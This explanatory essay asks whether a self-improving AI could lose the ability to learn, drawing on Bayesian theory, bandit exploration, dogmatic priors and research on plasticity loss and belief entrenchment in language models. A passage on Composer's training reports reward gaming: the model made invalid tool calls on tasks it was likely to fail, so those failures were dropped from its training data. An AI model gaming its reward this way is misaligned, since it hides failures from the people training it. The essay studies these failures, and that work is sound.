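# Could a self-improving AI become unable to learn?

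## What would it mean for an AI to become unable to learn?

A self-improving AI is a system that changes its own knowledge, learning method, code or design to perform better. In the best-known version of the idea, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1966 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could lead to a series of ever more capable successors. Much of the debate since then has been about how fast this improvement would happen. It might also stall, because a change the system makes to itself that helps with current tasks could leave it worse at learning new ones.

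*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a system can get better at its tasks without getting better at producing further improvements. A further worry is that a system's ability to learn could decline as it improves, perhaps until it permanently keeps a wrong belief or a limited method. In that end state, called lock-in, the system's own processes no longer produce, or no longer accept, the evidence that would correct it.

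### How a machine learns

A neural network is a web of simple units joined by numerical weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's explainer, equates learning with changes to these weights. They start out random. During training the network makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss scores how far the prediction fell from the right answer. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew a little, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

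new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss

If a weight is 0.50, the slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Training repeats this update for every weight over many examples. When the slope is zero, the weight does not change, however bad the prediction was.

A Bayesian learner works with explicit probabilities instead. It starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and turns it into a posterior by asking how well each hypothesis predicted what happened. For two rival hypotheses the rule is

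posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence under one ÷ probability under the other)

A hospital AI watching an outbreak that looks like flu might give a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the cause is a new disease. Then patients arrive with kidney damage, which is, say, ten times as likely under the new disease as under flu. Each such patient multiplies the odds of the new disease by ten, so three patients bring it to about even odds and five bring it to 99%. If the prior had been exactly zero, it would have stayed at zero even after five million patients. So both rules have a dead spot, a state in which new evidence changes nothing.

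Both learners need some inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. The first ten patients in the outbreak are consistent with flu, with a new virus, and with a virus that affects only people admitted on weekdays. The data so far cannot rule out the last hypothesis, so something in the learner has to make it unlikely. In a Bayesian learner this is the prior, while in a network it is the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure. A strong bias lets a system learn from few examples when it suits the world, but slows learning when it does not. A system that has become "set in its ways" may therefore just have learned efficiently, and it takes further evidence to show that anything has gone wrong.

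### What a system can change about itself

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, describe self-improvement as a loop. The current system proposes a changed version of itself, a test gives feedback on the change, and a rule decides whether to keep it. The next round starts from whichever version was kept. The change can be to the model's weights or to the software around the model, called the harness, which includes the instructions, stored memories, reusable skills and program code. For instance, the system SEAL writes its own training material and trains on it, while GEPA rewrites instructions without changing the weights.

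Lock-in depends more on how much of the self-improvement loop the system can reach than on which part it edits. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) arranges the field by this measure. At one end, a fixed rule written by people updates the memory, skills or parameters, much as in ordinary training. Further along, the agent edits itself. At the far end, it also edits the process that generates later edits, as in Hyperagents, where an editable "meta-agent" improves a second agent. The coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) sits in between. It rewrites its own code, but the underlying language model and the search procedure that picks which version to build on stay frozen, so the agent cannot damage them however bad its edits are.

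Most language models in public use in 2026 are closer to the ordinary end. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes their life cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers collect feedback and train a new version, but the weights of the version people are using do not change. When that version seems to have learned something about a user, it is reading the information from its context (the text it is given), which may include a memory file added by the software.

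An AI can still achieve a good deal by looking things up. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), storing feedback in memory raised Mistral Large's single-attempt success rate from 6.4% to 17.0% without changing its weights. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and rewrites its memories so that the agent improves over time. These changes are easy to undo. The memories are files, and developers can trace each one to its source and restore an earlier version, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*.

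Some companies do update weights using data from live use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its autocomplete model throughout the day, trained on which suggestions users accept. It also trains its larger coding model, Composer, on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version comes out as often as every five hours, after testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google is looking into models that go on learning after training ends (Axios, *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*). But *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, from the newsletter Gradient Flow, predicts that routine weight updates will arrive more slowly than memory and self-revised instructions, because companies will first want good answers on privacy,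 poisoned data and rollback. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a released model is loss of certification, since every benchmark report, safety review and sign-off refers to one exact set of weights.

A model with frozen weights is already literally unable to learn by changing its weights. This shouldn't count as lock-in, because the developer chose to freeze them and can reverse that by training the model again.

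### Four different failures

An AI could be "unable to learn" in several ways, which need different fixes. The hospital AI can illustrate all of them. Suppose the new disease is real, and that it looks like flu for a week and then attacks the kidneys.

The system may be unable to **represent** the new disease. Perhaps it can only choose from a list of 400 known diagnoses, or its records have no way to express that one symptom followed another. Learning theorists call the set of everything a learner could come to believe its hypothesis class, and here the truth about the disease is outside that class. Seeing more patients will not help unless somebody, or the system itself, enlarges the class. Some early discovery programs seem to have stalled in roughly this way.

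The AI may instead be able to represent the disease but unable to **update** towards it. Some setting of the network's weights would represent the disease, and doctors supply correctly labelled cases, but training barely changes the network. A Bayesian system that gives the disease a prior of zero is the extreme case. From the outside this looks much like a missing concept, but it can be fixed by resetting some numbers, without adding a concept. Networks trained for a long time on changing data can gradually lose their ability to update, which researchers call loss of plasticity.

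A system whose learning mechanism works may still never **see the evidence** it needs. Suppose the hospital AI orders a kidney test only when it suspects kidney disease. If it mistakes the early symptoms for flu, it orders no test and never sees a result that could correct the mistake. It lacks exploration, which means giving up some immediate reward to take an action that provides information.

A small real example comes from the training of Composer, which used to discard any case in which the model made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing them. The learning algorithm was working correctly, but the model had learned to keep corrections out of its own training data. The engineers noticed and began counting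 invalid calls as failures, whereas a system in charge of its own training data would have had to notice the problem itself.

Finally, the system may rank learning below its other options. If the hospital rewards it for quick diagnoses, it may clear the queue rather than study an odd cluster of kidney cases, even though it could do the study and would learn from it.

An engineer could tell most of these apart with two checks. The first is to train the system on labelled cases of the new disease. If it learns, the problem was in the evidence or the motivation. If it doesn't, the second check is to train a fresh copy of the same design, with new random weights, on the same cases. If the fresh copy learns, that points to an updating failure in the old one. If it also fails, that suggests the design cannot represent the disease, though a poor training method would give the same result. Real cases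 will often involve more than one of these problems, since a system with a very low prior on the new disease also has a reason not to order the test that would raise it.

### Forgetting, and limits from outside

Forgetting is a different problem from being unable to learn, because a system could forget everything it knew last month and still learn quickly today. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on twenty invented facts, one after another (one concerned a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C). The model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when each fact was taught with one repeated sentence, and 46% when each was taught with 24 varied examples. Retention depended on how the later facts were taught, and the way the earlier fact itself had been taught made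 no clear difference. Even when the model taught with repeated sentences failed every question about a fact, it typically kept about 69% of the increase that training had produced in the probability of the sentence stating that fact.

Reducing one of the two problems tends to worsen the other, which researchers call the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network stores old and new knowledge in the same weights, so an update large enough to absorb something new can disturb what is already there. Setting the learning rate to zero would prevent all forgetting, but also all learning. The same tension appears even when the weights never change. In *Learning on the Job*, the kind of memory that produced the largest gains retained 65% of the solutions already found, compared with 88% for the alternative.

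Better methods can ease the trade-off between learning new things and remembering old ones. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch factory data covering 25 product configurations, where a model has to learn each new configuration while the old ones are still in production. Methods designed for continual learning cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to alternatives such as plain retraining on the new data. The danger for a self-improving system is that it will use the easiest protection against forgetting, which is to freeze whatever works, and so give up plasticity.

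Progress can also slow without any damage to the learner, for example when computing power or data runs short. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence has too little support, partly because good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. He cites an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014, which the industry offset by spending far more on it. An AI slowed in this way can still learn, and would show it if given an easier problem.

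### Slower, blocked, or finished

An AI's loss of learning ability can also vary in severity. The hospital AI might need 10,000 cases to learn a new disease where it once needed 1,000. It might learn new lung diseases as fast as ever but be unable to learn anything new about kidneys. Or it might be permanently unable to learn anything from any data. Most of the evidence concerns slower learning or a block in one area, and does not show that an AI can permanently lose the ability to learn.

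Slower learning can still become serious if it compounds. If each round of self-improvement made the next one need 10% more data, then after fifty increases a round would need about 117 times the original amount, and a system with a fixed data budget would have stopped long before that. The 10% figure is hypothetical, and whether anything similar happens in real systems is an empirical question.

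Permanence is much harder to establish, because no experiment runs forever. Establishing it requires a proof, or at least an argument that the mechanism rules out recovery. Whether the loss is permanent also depends on what counts as part of the system. A network that can no longer learn by its own rule may learn well after an engineer resets part of it.

### Measuring the ability to learn

Comparing a system's performance on successive new tasks shows whether it is losing the ability to learn only if the tasks are equally hard. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, used the same probe task each time instead. They trained language models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of each, and then repeated the cycle. At the end of every cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on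 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and recorded how its error fell. They then discarded the copy, so that Vietnamese was still new to the model the next time.

The score is the area under the error curve. A copy whose error drops early has a small area, and one that learns slowly has a large one. The change after cycle *k*, as a percentage of the first cycle's area, is

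100 × (area after cycle *k* ÷ area after cycle 1 − 1)

so +2 means an area 2% larger than at the start. The team also reset the optimizer, the part of the training software that keeps running averages of past steps, before each task. Any slowdown they found would therefore lie in the weights.

The score reflects both what a model already knows and how quickly it learns. Training on eight other languages may give the model a head start on Vietnamese, which shrinks the area even if the model has become slower at learning what is new to it. The score could therefore miss early damage. And since the training budget is fixed, a large area cannot show whether the copy would have learned Vietnamese with more training.

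A bigger limitation, for a self-improving AI, is that the experimenters supply the Vietnamese data. This kind of probe can detect failures of updating and perhaps of representation, but a system that never looks for unfamiliar data, or that ranks studying it below everything else, would still pass. Detecting those failures requires observing what the system does on its own. For example, Composer went through a phase of asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. The problem showed up in a chart of how often it made edits.

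## Can accumulated beliefs stop a rational learner from changing its mind?

Five patients with kidney damage were enough to raise the probability the hospital AI gave to a new disease from 1 in 1,000 to 99%. Statisticians have proved theorems showing, roughly, that good evidence will outweigh a rational learner's old beliefs like this if certain conditions hold. A learner that fails one of those conditions can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still hold a wrong belief forever.

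### When evidence outweighs the prior

Suppose one hospital AI gives the new disease a prior of 1 in 10 and another gives it 1 in a million. Each kidney patient multiplies both AIs' odds by ten. After nine patients, the first AI's odds are about 100 million to one and the second's are about 1,000 to one, a probability of 99.9%. Their odds still differ by the same factor as at the start, but both AIs now make almost the same predictions and would treat the tenth patient alike.

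There is a simple limit on how much a bad prior can cost. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. If the true hypothesis has prior *w*, then for any run of observations, however long,

learner's probability for the data ≥ *w* × true hypothesis's probability for the data

because the true hypothesis contributes that much to the average on its own. Take *w* to be one in a million. A learner that kept giving each observation only half the probability it deserved would break this limit after twenty observations, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. So its predictions have to improve. When *w* is zero, the limit is zero too and guarantees nothing.

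David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2018) identifies its main assumption as absolute continuity, which means roughly that neither learner may give probability zero to something the other thinks possible. Machine learning researchers often assume a "grain of truth", meaning that the learner's hypothesis class contains the world it is actually in. Under that assumption, a Bayesian's predictions converge to the truth even if the future doesn't resemble the past, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025).

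Philosophers have questioned how reassuring this is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out that the theorems make two learners *certain* that their opinions will merge, which is weaker than saying that they will. Learning may also be very slow. If each patient were only 1% more likely under the new disease than under flu, an AI that initially gave the new disease a 1 in 1,000 chance would need about 700 patients to reach even odds, instead of three. Gordon Belot, by contrast, objects that the theorems are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, he thinks they require a learner to be arrogantly sure of its own success.

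### Beliefs that no evidence can move

A hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero, so philosophers have proposed a norm, called regularity, of never giving zero to anything that could be true. Ordinary Bayesian updating makes this norm hard to follow, because it gives probability zero to whatever the evidence rules out. Suppose a lab reports that a patient's kidneys are normal and the AI records the result as certain. The possibility that the kidneys are damaged now has probability zero, and even if the lab mixed up the samples, no later evidence can raise that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another rule, Jeffrey conditionalization, under which the AI could treat the lab result as 98% likely to be right and leave room for a correction.

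Computers can also round very small probabilities to zero. In the usual 64-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so if a hypothesis's probability falls by a factor of ten with each observation, it will round to exactly zero after about 324 observations. Programmers avoid this by storing the logarithms of probabilities. A self-improving AI might also delete unlikely hypotheses to save memory, which has the same effect and is much easier to do by accident.

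Giving the truth probability zero is dangerous only if the learner also rules out everything near the truth. For example, a learner that spreads its belief evenly over all possible biases of a coin gives probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.5. But after 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, it will put nearly all its belief on biases very close to 0.5, and its predictions will be fine.

Nor is it enough to avoid zeros. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Inductive Bias*, imagines drawing balls from an urn of ten, without putting them back, and getting three reds in a row. What the learner should expect next depends on what it believed about how the balls got there:

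| Prior belief about the urn | Chance the first ball is red | Chance the fourth is red, after three reds |
|---|---|---|
| It holds exactly five red and five white balls | 1/2 | 2/7 |
| Each ball was red with the same unknown probability, anywhere from 0 to 1 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Each ball was independently red with probability 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The learner in the last row never learns from a run because it treats every ball as a separate event with fixed odds. A prior that looks perfectly open-minded can also prevent learning. If a learner gives equal probability to all 1,024 possible sequences of ten red or white balls and then sees nine reds, two sequences are left, one ending in red and one in white, and they are still equally likely. The learner knows no more about the tenth ball than it did about the first, even though it never gave any sequence a zero prior.

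A little doubt is enough to keep a prior from blocking learning. Suppose a learner is 99.9% sure that draws from a very large urn are independent and 50–50, and gives the other 0.1% to the idea that red has a fixed but unknown probability, with all values equally likely. Twenty reds in a row have a probability of about one in a million under the first idea and 1 in 21 under the second. After seeing them, the learner is 98% sure of the second idea and gives the next ball about a 95% chance of being red. A prior therefore blocks learning only if it gives almost no probability to alternatives like this one, which is unlikely in a system with many competing hypotheses unless the system prunes them.

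In a comment below the essay, Yudkowsky extends the idea to self-modifying AI. He argues that, from a Bayesian point of view, the prior already covers even a learner's rewriting of its own source code, because it determines in advance how the learner will respond to every possible history. If he is right, experience can never damage an ideal Bayesian's ability to learn, and any flaw in that ability was in the prior from the start. This is less reassuring for real systems, because an AI that rewrites its update rule to run faster may end up with a rule that no longer matches its original prior, or any prior.

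### The same evidence, read differently

Accumulated beliefs can also change what a piece of evidence means. Nielsen and Stewart give a coin-toss example that can be adapted to the hospital. Two AIs each think a patient has a 50% chance of having the new disease. They order a test, but there is a rumour that the lab has swapped its "positive" and "negative" labels. One AI is 90% sure that the labels are right, and the other is 90% sure that they are swapped. When the test comes back positive, the first AI raises its estimate to 90% and the second lowers its estimate to 10%.

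Neither AI has made a mistake in reasoning. More tests of the same kind won't settle their disagreement, because if half of all patients have the disease, half the results will be positive whether or not the labels are swapped. The AIs will disagree about every new patient, and be equally confident each time. A different kind of evidence would settle it, such as following a few patients to see who gets sick. An AI that has become convinced that a source of corrections is unreliable may therefore read the corrections as support for what it already thinks.

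### When the truth is not on the list

So far the truth has been among the learner's hypotheses, even if at a very low probability. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the truth is missing altogether. Robert Berk's standard result from 1966, taught in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), is that the learner's beliefs then concentrate on whichever available hypothesis is closest to the truth. "Closest" means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the log probability of the data under the true hypothesis exceeds that under the other. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extends the result to much richer models.

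Say a drug helps two-thirds of patients, but the hospital AI has only considered that it helps 50% or 90%. Out of every three patients, two typically recover. The odds in favour of "50%" then change by a factor of

(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 1.54

After 99 typical patients, the AI favours 50% by more than a million to one, even though 50% is wrong. More data makes it more confident because it compares only two answers, both wrong, and 50% is less wrong.

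The AI could notice the problem by checking how likely its data would be if the drug really helped 50% of patients. In that case, fewer than one in a thousand trials would produce 66 or more recoveries out of 99. Bayes' rule doesn't include this check, since it compares hypotheses with each other and not with some standard of fit. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues that statisticians should use such non-Bayesian checks because in practice every model is false. It also notes that when two wrong hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may swing between them forever.

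Peter Grünwald and John Langford found a classification problem with infinitely many parameters in which the learner never recovers. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that the learner always keeps most of its belief on some bad model, but which bad model keeps changing. This lock-in is odd because the learner appears from the outside to be changing its mind all the time.

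When a learner also acts, its wrong beliefs influence the data it gets. Suppose the hospital AI is choosing between treatments A and B for an illness that it thinks must be bacterial or viral, but that is actually neither.

| | Recover on A | Recover on B |
|---|---|---|
| If the illness is bacterial | 60% | 50% |
| If the illness is viral | 40% | 70% |
| What actually happens | 60% | 80% |

Early on, the AI decides that the illness is bacterial, so it mostly gives A, but to be careful it gives B to one patient in five. Out of every 100 patients, 80 get A and 48 of them recover, which favours "bacterial" by about 657 to 1. The other 20 get B and 16 recover, which favours "viral" by about 28 to 1. Overall, the odds of "bacterial" rise 23-fold with every 100 patients. The AI becomes more and more certain that A is the better treatment, even though in its own records 80% of patients recover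 on B and 60% on A. The evidence would favour "viral" only if the AI gave B to about a third of patients or more.

The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo study traps like this one in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an action is best given a belief, and that belief is the closest available fit to the data the action produces. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026) notes that in many learning problems, if a short-sighted decision maker settles on one action, that action must be part of such an equilibrium. My hospital AI's steady one-in-five experiment changes the details but not the outcome, and Esponda and Pouzo stress that beliefs can stay wrong even under persistent experimentation.

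A plain tally of recoveries would have solved the problem, so the fix is a richer hypothesis class, though a class can also become too flexible to learn from. Getting the truth into the class is unusually hard for a self-improving AI because its world includes itself and any other learners it deals with, all of which are changing. Meulemans and colleagues call securing a grain of truth in such settings a central and non-trivial challenge. Their construction achieves this, but only for an idealized agent that considers every computable universe. A real system will have to use a class that leaves the truth out, so it needs a way to notice when all its hypotheses fit badly.

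### Evidence the learner never collects

Even a learner that considers the true hypothesis and has a sensible prior can get stuck if it has to choose what to try. The textbook example is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent repeatedly picks one of two arms. The safe arm pays 0.5 every time, and the other pays 1 or 0. The agent has never tried the second arm, so it starts with a uniform prior over how often that arm pays 1. The actual rate is 90%.

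Suppose the agent always picks the arm with the higher expected payoff right now, and tries the unknown arm when they are tied. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its estimate for the unknown arm is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*s* + *f* + 2)

which drops below 0.5 as soon as failures outnumber successes. At that point the agent switches to the safe arm. The safe arm teaches it nothing about the other one, so the estimate never changes and it never goes back.

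Call the chance of this happening *q*. The first try fails with probability 0.1, and the agent gives up. Otherwise it is one success ahead, and to give up it must first lose that lead and then fall one behind. Each of those steps also has probability *q*, so

*q* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *q*²

The solution is *q* = 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. The other solution, 1, can't be right for an arm that usually gives a reward. Most of these failures happen because the first try gives no reward. The agent then believes that the arm gives a reward a third of the time, and it loses 0.4 per round in every later round.

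This problem gets worse as the safe arm improves. If the safe arm paid 0.6, the agent would never try the unknown arm, because it initially estimates that arm's payoff at only 0.5. A self-improving AI that keeps refining its current method raises the payoff of its safe arm, so an untried method must look more promising before the AI will test it. The untried method may be much better, but an AI that looks only at immediate results has no reason to try it.

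A patient agent does better because it counts the value of what it might learn, but it can still give up too soon. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* traces this result to work by Michael Rothschild in 1974 and others. Suppose the agent values each round's reward at 99% of the previous round's, and its first four tries of the unknown arm all fail. It now expects that arm to succeed one time in six, so trying it again would mean giving up an expected 0.5 − 1/6, or about 0.33. Even if one more try would reveal the arm's true success rate, knowing it would be worth only 1/384 per round on average. All future rounds together count for 99 present ones, so the total value is about 0.26. This is less than 0.33, so the agent quits. An arm that succeeds 90% of the time has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing four times in a row, so the agent has at least that chance of abandoning the better arm forever. More patience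 reduces the risk, but any fixed discount leaves some.

The agent in this case is doing nothing wrong by its own standards. A decision theorist with the same prior and discount rate would also tell it to quit.

### The dogmatic prior

The standard candidate for the most powerful learner anyone has defined is AIXI, an idealized agent proposed by Marcus Hutter that is far too demanding to run on a real computer. AIXI gives a positive prior to every computable environment, which rules out zero priors and, if the world is computable, misspecification. It then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, but it doesn't necessarily learn what would have happened if it had acted differently.

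Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use that gap to build what they call a dogmatic prior. Start with any ordinary AIXI prior, and any policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a computer could follow. Now add one more environment, which can be called the hell world. As long as the agent follows the policy, the hell world behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. The first time the agent does anything else, it gets zero reward forever. The new prior is

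½ × hell world + (ε/2) × ordinary prior

where ε is a small number. (The weights may add up to less than 1 in this setting.) With ε = 0.1, the hell world gets a share of 1/1.1, or 91%, and the ordinary prior gets 9%.

While the agent follows the policy, the two parts predict exactly the same observations. Bayes' rule moves belief only when predictions differ, so the hell world stays at 91% after a billion steps, just as it was at the beginning. Now compare the choices, with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1. Deviating earns nothing in the hell world and at best 1 otherwise, so it looks worth at most

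0.91 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 ≈ 0.09

The agent will therefore stick to any policy it expects to earn more than 0.1. It could earn 0.15 and never try another policy, even if one would earn 0.95.

This construction is extreme, and a single accidental deviation that earned any reward would refute the hell world, under which that outcome has zero probability. The construction also requires an unlucky or adversarial choice of prior. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, so it depends on the programming language used to measure their length. The choice of language adds only a bounded number of errors in pure prediction, but there is no such guarantee for an agent that acts, and Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can keep the bias of its prior indefinitely.

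I think the more realistic worry is that a system could pick up a dogmatic belief as it learns. Suppose one early death leads the hospital AI to believe that withholding antibiotics from feverish patients is usually fatal. It then gives antibiotics to everyone with a fever. Most of them recover, as they would have without the drugs, but the AI never discovers its mistake because it never sees an untreated patient.

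### Exploration and its price

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. Leike and Hutter mention adding an exploration component, making the agent seek knowledge, and making it optimistic. All three can work on the examples above, but some have greater drawbacks than others.

In the bandit problem, an optimistic agent starts as if it had already seen five successes from the unknown arm. It gives up on the arm only when observed failures outnumber observed successes by six. If the arm succeeds 90% of the time, the chance of this happening is (1/9)⁶, or about 1 in 530,000. If the arm succeeds only 10% of the time, the optimistic agent takes an average of 7.5 tries to give up, compared with 1.25 for the original agent. Each try loses an average of 0.4 units of reward, so the average total loss is 3 units instead of 0.5.

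An agent using Thompson sampling, a common method, picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes it, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. After one failure in the bandit problem, the agent still believes there is a 25% chance that the unknown arm is better, so it tries that arm again with probability 25% in each round. With the dogmatic prior, it would act as if the hell world were false about one time in eleven, and one rewarded deviation would be enough to change its mind. But it will never act on a hypothesis to which it assigns probability zero.

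A knowledge-seeking agent values information for its own sake. Under the dogmatic prior, it learns nothing about whether the hell world is real by following the policy, but it could find out by deviating once. It would therefore deviate immediately, which is a problem if the hell world is real.

Some worlds contain irreversible traps. If each untested action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Exploring less and less often doesn't fully remove this danger. If the agent explores with probability 1/*t* in round *t*, those probabilities add up without limit, so it will explore infinitely often and will eventually fall into a trap if one is always within reach of a random action. If it instead explores with probability 1/*t*², starting from round two, it will explore less than once on average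 in its lifetime, so it will probably survive but may never learn.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a general version of this dilemma. Under an assumption about how dangerous the true environment is, an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. They propose instead an agent that explores by letting a mentor act for it. This agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the mentor, not to become optimal.

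So refusing to explore is sometimes the right decision, but an agent can't always tell from its own data when it is. An AI in the hell world and an AI that wrongly believes it is in the hell world have exactly the same experiences as long as neither explores. To find out which it is, an AI needs information from outside, such as from a mentor, a simulation, or another agent that took the risk.

### Do language models change their minds?

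Language models don't keep an explicit list of hypotheses, so none of these theorems applies to them directly, but researchers can test whether they update as a Bayesian would. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a rational learner can't predict which way its own belief will move. If you are 70% sure of something but expect more thinking to leave you 80% sure on average, you should already be 80% sure. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

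The researchers asked six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, to reason through three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference had accepted a paper, given its reviews. A second model read the reasoning and scored how strongly the first one believed its answer at each step, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line:

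change in belief = *M* × earlier belief + constant

*M* should be zero for a Bayesian. A positive *M* means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

When the models reasoned step by step on their own, *M* was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. These values are small, but they apply to each step of reasoning. If *M* stays at 0.1 and a belief of 0.5 does not drift, a belief that starts at 0.6 will drift to about 0.76 after ten steps without any new evidence.

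Telling the models to think critically barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.082 with an instruction to stick to the first view. Debate looked more promising for forecasts. When two copies of a model argued opposite sides, *M* was negative in 12 of 18 cases, and none of the 18 was statistically distinguishable from zero. On paper reviews, however, debate often made entrenchment worse.

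A model could also have a positive *M* without being stubborn if it starts out too cautious and rightly moves away from 0.5 as it thinks. The link between *M* and accuracy is evidence against this explanation. In forecasting, setups with *M* near zero did slightly better than guessing 50% every time, and those with *M* at about 0.04 did worse than guessing. But He and colleagues say they couldn't show the same link for paper reviews, where the "right" answer is a noisy committee decision. Scoring errors probably don't explain the positive *M*, since random errors in the earlier belief would lower it.

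The bigger limitation is that the experiment tested how models reason about information they already had, not how they respond to new evidence from outside. The earlier results that He and colleagues review are mixed on that question. Ritwik Gupta and colleagues found in 2025 that language models given enough coin flips update roughly in line with Bayes' rule, even from a biased starting point. Linlu Qiu and colleagues found the same year that models didn't update properly about a user's preferences over several rounds of conversation, although training them to imitate an ideal Bayesian helped. The models in all this work are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

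For a model with frozen weights, an entrenched belief normally disappears when the conversation ends. It is a bigger problem when the system writes its conclusions to memory, because the next session then starts from a belief that the last one inflated. A stored estimate of "76% likely" looks the same whether it came from evidence or from ten rounds of the model reinforcing its own conclusion.

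## Do neural networks lose the ability to learn as they train?

Training a language model on new evidence changes its weights, and each round of training starts from the weights that the last round produced. Those weights can be a worse starting point than random ones, even if all the data was correct. A model that saves its conclusions as notes instead can delete them later.

### Image networks and a robot ant

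Psychology papers from around 2000 first showed that neural networks can lose the ability to learn as they train, according to *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024). This loss matters less to developers who freeze their networks after training.

A company that receives new data every day would like to keep training yesterday's network, a shortcut called warm-starting. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained an image network on half of the photographs until it stopped improving, and then on all of them. They trained a second network on all the photographs, starting from random weights. Both networks classified their training photographs about equally well. On photographs they had never seen, the fresh network scored 56.2% and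 the warm-started one 51.7%. With Adam, a more sophisticated optimizer, the scores were 78.0% and 74.4%. Even a few passes through the first half of the data lowered accuracy on unseen photographs somewhat.

Some training settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting over. The final weights also bore little resemblance to the initial ones, so the network had effectively lost the benefit of its earlier training.

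The warm-started network could still fit the new photographs, but what it learned from them carried over less well to other photographs. Researchers use "loss of plasticity" both for this problem and for a failure to fit new data at all, and a remedy for one doesn't always help with the other.

Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks, one after another. Each task was to distinguish between two categories, such as cats and houses, from the 1,000 in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. That gives about half a million possible tasks of similar difficulty. The networks got up to 88% of test pictures right on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler model, and with some settings they did worse.

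In a second experiment, the network had to tell apart five categories, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old ones. At first it was more accurate than networks trained from scratch on the same categories. After about 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than theirs.

The most severe failure involved a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and error. The researchers changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. A standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. When they kept the friction constant, the ant improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The ant's data still changed in this case because the way it walked changed. A self-improving AI would face the same difficulty, because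 each change in its behaviour would change the data it learns from next.

### Eight language models and a Vietnamese test

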